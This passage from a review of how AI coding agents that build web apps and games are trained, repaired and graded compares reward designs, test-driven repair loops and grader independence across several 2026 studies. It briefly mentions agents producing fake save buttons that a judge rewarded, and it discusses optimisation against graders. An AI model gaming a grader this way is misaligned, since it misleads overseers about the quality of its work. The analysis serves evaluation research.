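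Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, trained a model with 27 billion parameters using a reward that involves no clicking at all. The reward is

R = G × (0.6D + 0.4V),

where G is 1 if the application builds, starts and appears in a browser, and 0 otherwise. D comes from automatic checks, such as whether the page contains the required sections or how closely it matches a reference picture. V is a vision model's score for a screenshot. When the task is to build a page from a description, functionality counts for about 7% of the quality score, and the vision model has to guess it from the page's appearance.

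The final test is much stricter. An agent operates each of 40 finished applications and grades 1,125 checks that the builder never saw. A requirement counts as satisfied only if every check under it gets the top grade. Training raised the share of satisfied requirements from 64.8% to 72.8%, and the score for interactions alone from 79.8% to 90.8%. So the model improved at interactions that the reward did not cover. Part of the gain came from delivering more applications, since the original model failed to deliver two of the 40. Without those two, its interaction score rises to 84.0%, and the gain from training is still about seven points.

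On a second benchmark, Vision2Web, the increase in websites that run may explain the whole gain. The functional score rose from 45.7% to 67.1%, while the share of websites that ran rose from 48.5% to 80.3%. Websites that don't run score zero, so the functional score among those that did run fell from roughly 94% to 84%. The additional websites may have been harder, but one would also expect this drop from a reward that gives nothing to an application that fails to start.

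In a human comparison on the 40 tasks, WebCoder beat the original model 13 times, tied 17 times and lost 10 times. This is weak evidence of improvement, though the judges saw only screenshots and could have missed better interactions. Dou and colleagues also tested training without their methods for dividing credit and handling long sessions, and both mattered. They didn't test a reward that includes real clicks, so we don't know whether it would have helped.

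### Repairing an application without training the model

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied feedback by itself in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*. Their tool, TDDev, starts each application, has an agent carry out tests in a browser, and turns each failure into a report of what the agent tried and saw. The builder then makes repairs. Testing and repair can happen feature by feature or for the whole application at once, with at most five attempts, or the builder can decide when to test. In every condition, including the one without this loop, the builder can read the tests before it starts.

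The table shows average scores on 20 applications from WebGen-Bench:

| Builder and tester | No loop | Feature by feature | Whole application | Builder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 does both | 67.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5 does both | 75.0% | 79.8% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3.5 builds, Sonnet tests | 75.0% | 84.4% | 81.8% | 84.4% |

The gains over "no loop" don't isolate the value of testing, because the loop also gives the builder more attempts and far more computation. A fairer baseline would let the builder revise its work just as often without test results. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, since both use the same builder and limits on attempts. Replacing only the tester added 5 to 11 points.

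Qwen3.5 was a poor tester because it blamed applications for its own mistakes. In one case, it could see the control it needed but kept giving the browser an invalid description of it, and this used up all five attempts. When Qwen3.5 did the testing, 56.2% of tests failed and the builder abandoned 48.8% of features, compared with 21.3% and 12.1% when Sonnet did it.

These results undermine one of the paper's conclusions. In a separate check on small applications, the testing agent rejected all 20 broken cases and 5 of 20 working ones. Liang and colleagues call these false rejections "conservative but safe", because they lead only to an unnecessary repair. But an unnecessary repair can damage working code or use up the last attempt while a real fault still needs fixing, as seems to have happened with Qwen3.5.

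Repairs can make an application worse, even when the builder is capable. When the model MiniMax M3 repaired whole applications, the average score during development rose from 69.4% to 73.4% by the third attempt, then fell to 72.4% by the fifth. The scores of 14 of the 20 applications fell after at least one repair. Some of these drops may be tester errors, but saving every version and delivering the best one would still be sensible.

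*Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds this precaution into a system called Play2Evolve. An agent writes a program that plays the game, other agents diagnose faults from the recording, and a builder produces one or two revised versions. A judge compares recordings of the old and new games and keeps a revision only if it fixes the fault and breaks nothing important. After these repairs, the system plans new content and goes through a similar cycle.

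On GameCraft-Bench, a set of 140 game-building tasks, Play2Evolve's average score rose from 50.8 for the first versions to 54.5 after repairs and 60.1 after new content. Mao and colleagues gave the same total number of tokens to Play2Code, a rival system that learns from play, and it reached 52.5. Play2Evolve had already passed that score after repairs, with less than half of the tokens, so its lead doesn't come simply from using more tokens. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the system is responsible, because the two systems differ in planning and selection as well as in how they play.

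On GAMEASG-BENCH, the share of games that passed every required check rose from 35.7% to 57.4% after repairs, but adding new content didn't raise it further. The benchmark doesn't score art or extra content, so the games may have improved in ways it didn't measure.

The judge that compares versions can detect only the problems that appear in the recordings. If the playing program never starts a second round, a revision that breaks the second round will look harmless, and the system may keep it. The risk is greater when an agent adds content, because the game grows while the recordings may still cover only its opening.

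### Why the final score needs a different grader

Selecting the highest-scoring version of an output is enough to make its score too high on average. Suppose an agent makes four equally good versions of a game and the grader's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. Grading the selected version again and using the new score removes this bias if the new errors are independent of the old ones.

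Systematic errors are worse, because grading again with the same model or the same tests can repeat them. If the judge that rewarded the fake save buttons also sets the final score, the report will show steady progress. The studies differ in how well they guard against this:

| Study | Grader used for improvement | Grader used for the final score |
|---|---|---|
| *The Verification Horizon*, web pages | Interactive judge | People, and a benchmark that uses the interactive judge |
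| Lu and colleagues | Vision model Qwen2.5-VL-32B | The same model for functions, GPT-4o for appearance |
| Dou and colleagues | Automatic checks and a vision model that sees screenshots | Other models that operate the application |
| Liang and colleagues | The benchmark's tests, reformatted | The same tests in their original form, always run by Sonnet |
| Mao and colleagues | Agents that play and compare versions | Two benchmarks whose verdicts the system never sees, and people |

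Using the same tests to guide and score an agent's work is a smaller problem when the tests provide feedback than when they are used for training. If a client has approved the tests, repairing an application until it passes them is good work. Passing shows that the agent can meet known requirements, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can meet unwritten ones. The same limit applies to the revised games in A2Z GameSpec-Bench, where one contract supplied both the feedback and the score.

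In Liang and colleagues' third row, Sonnet is also the tester and the final judge. Part of the gain over Qwen3.5's own feedback could therefore come from learning what Sonnet accepts. Using a third model as the final judge would have settled this.

Using a different model as the final grader is only a partial safeguard, because both models can miss the same faults, for example by stopping before the second round. It helps more if the final grader also collects different evidence, such as by playing longer or using new inputs. People should also check a sample of the trained model's outputs.

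The final grader can also become less reliable with repeated use. A developer who trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best final score has begun to optimise against that grader, even if no version received its scores as a reward. The developer then needs new tests, or people who haven't judged any of the versions, to find out how good the chosen model is.
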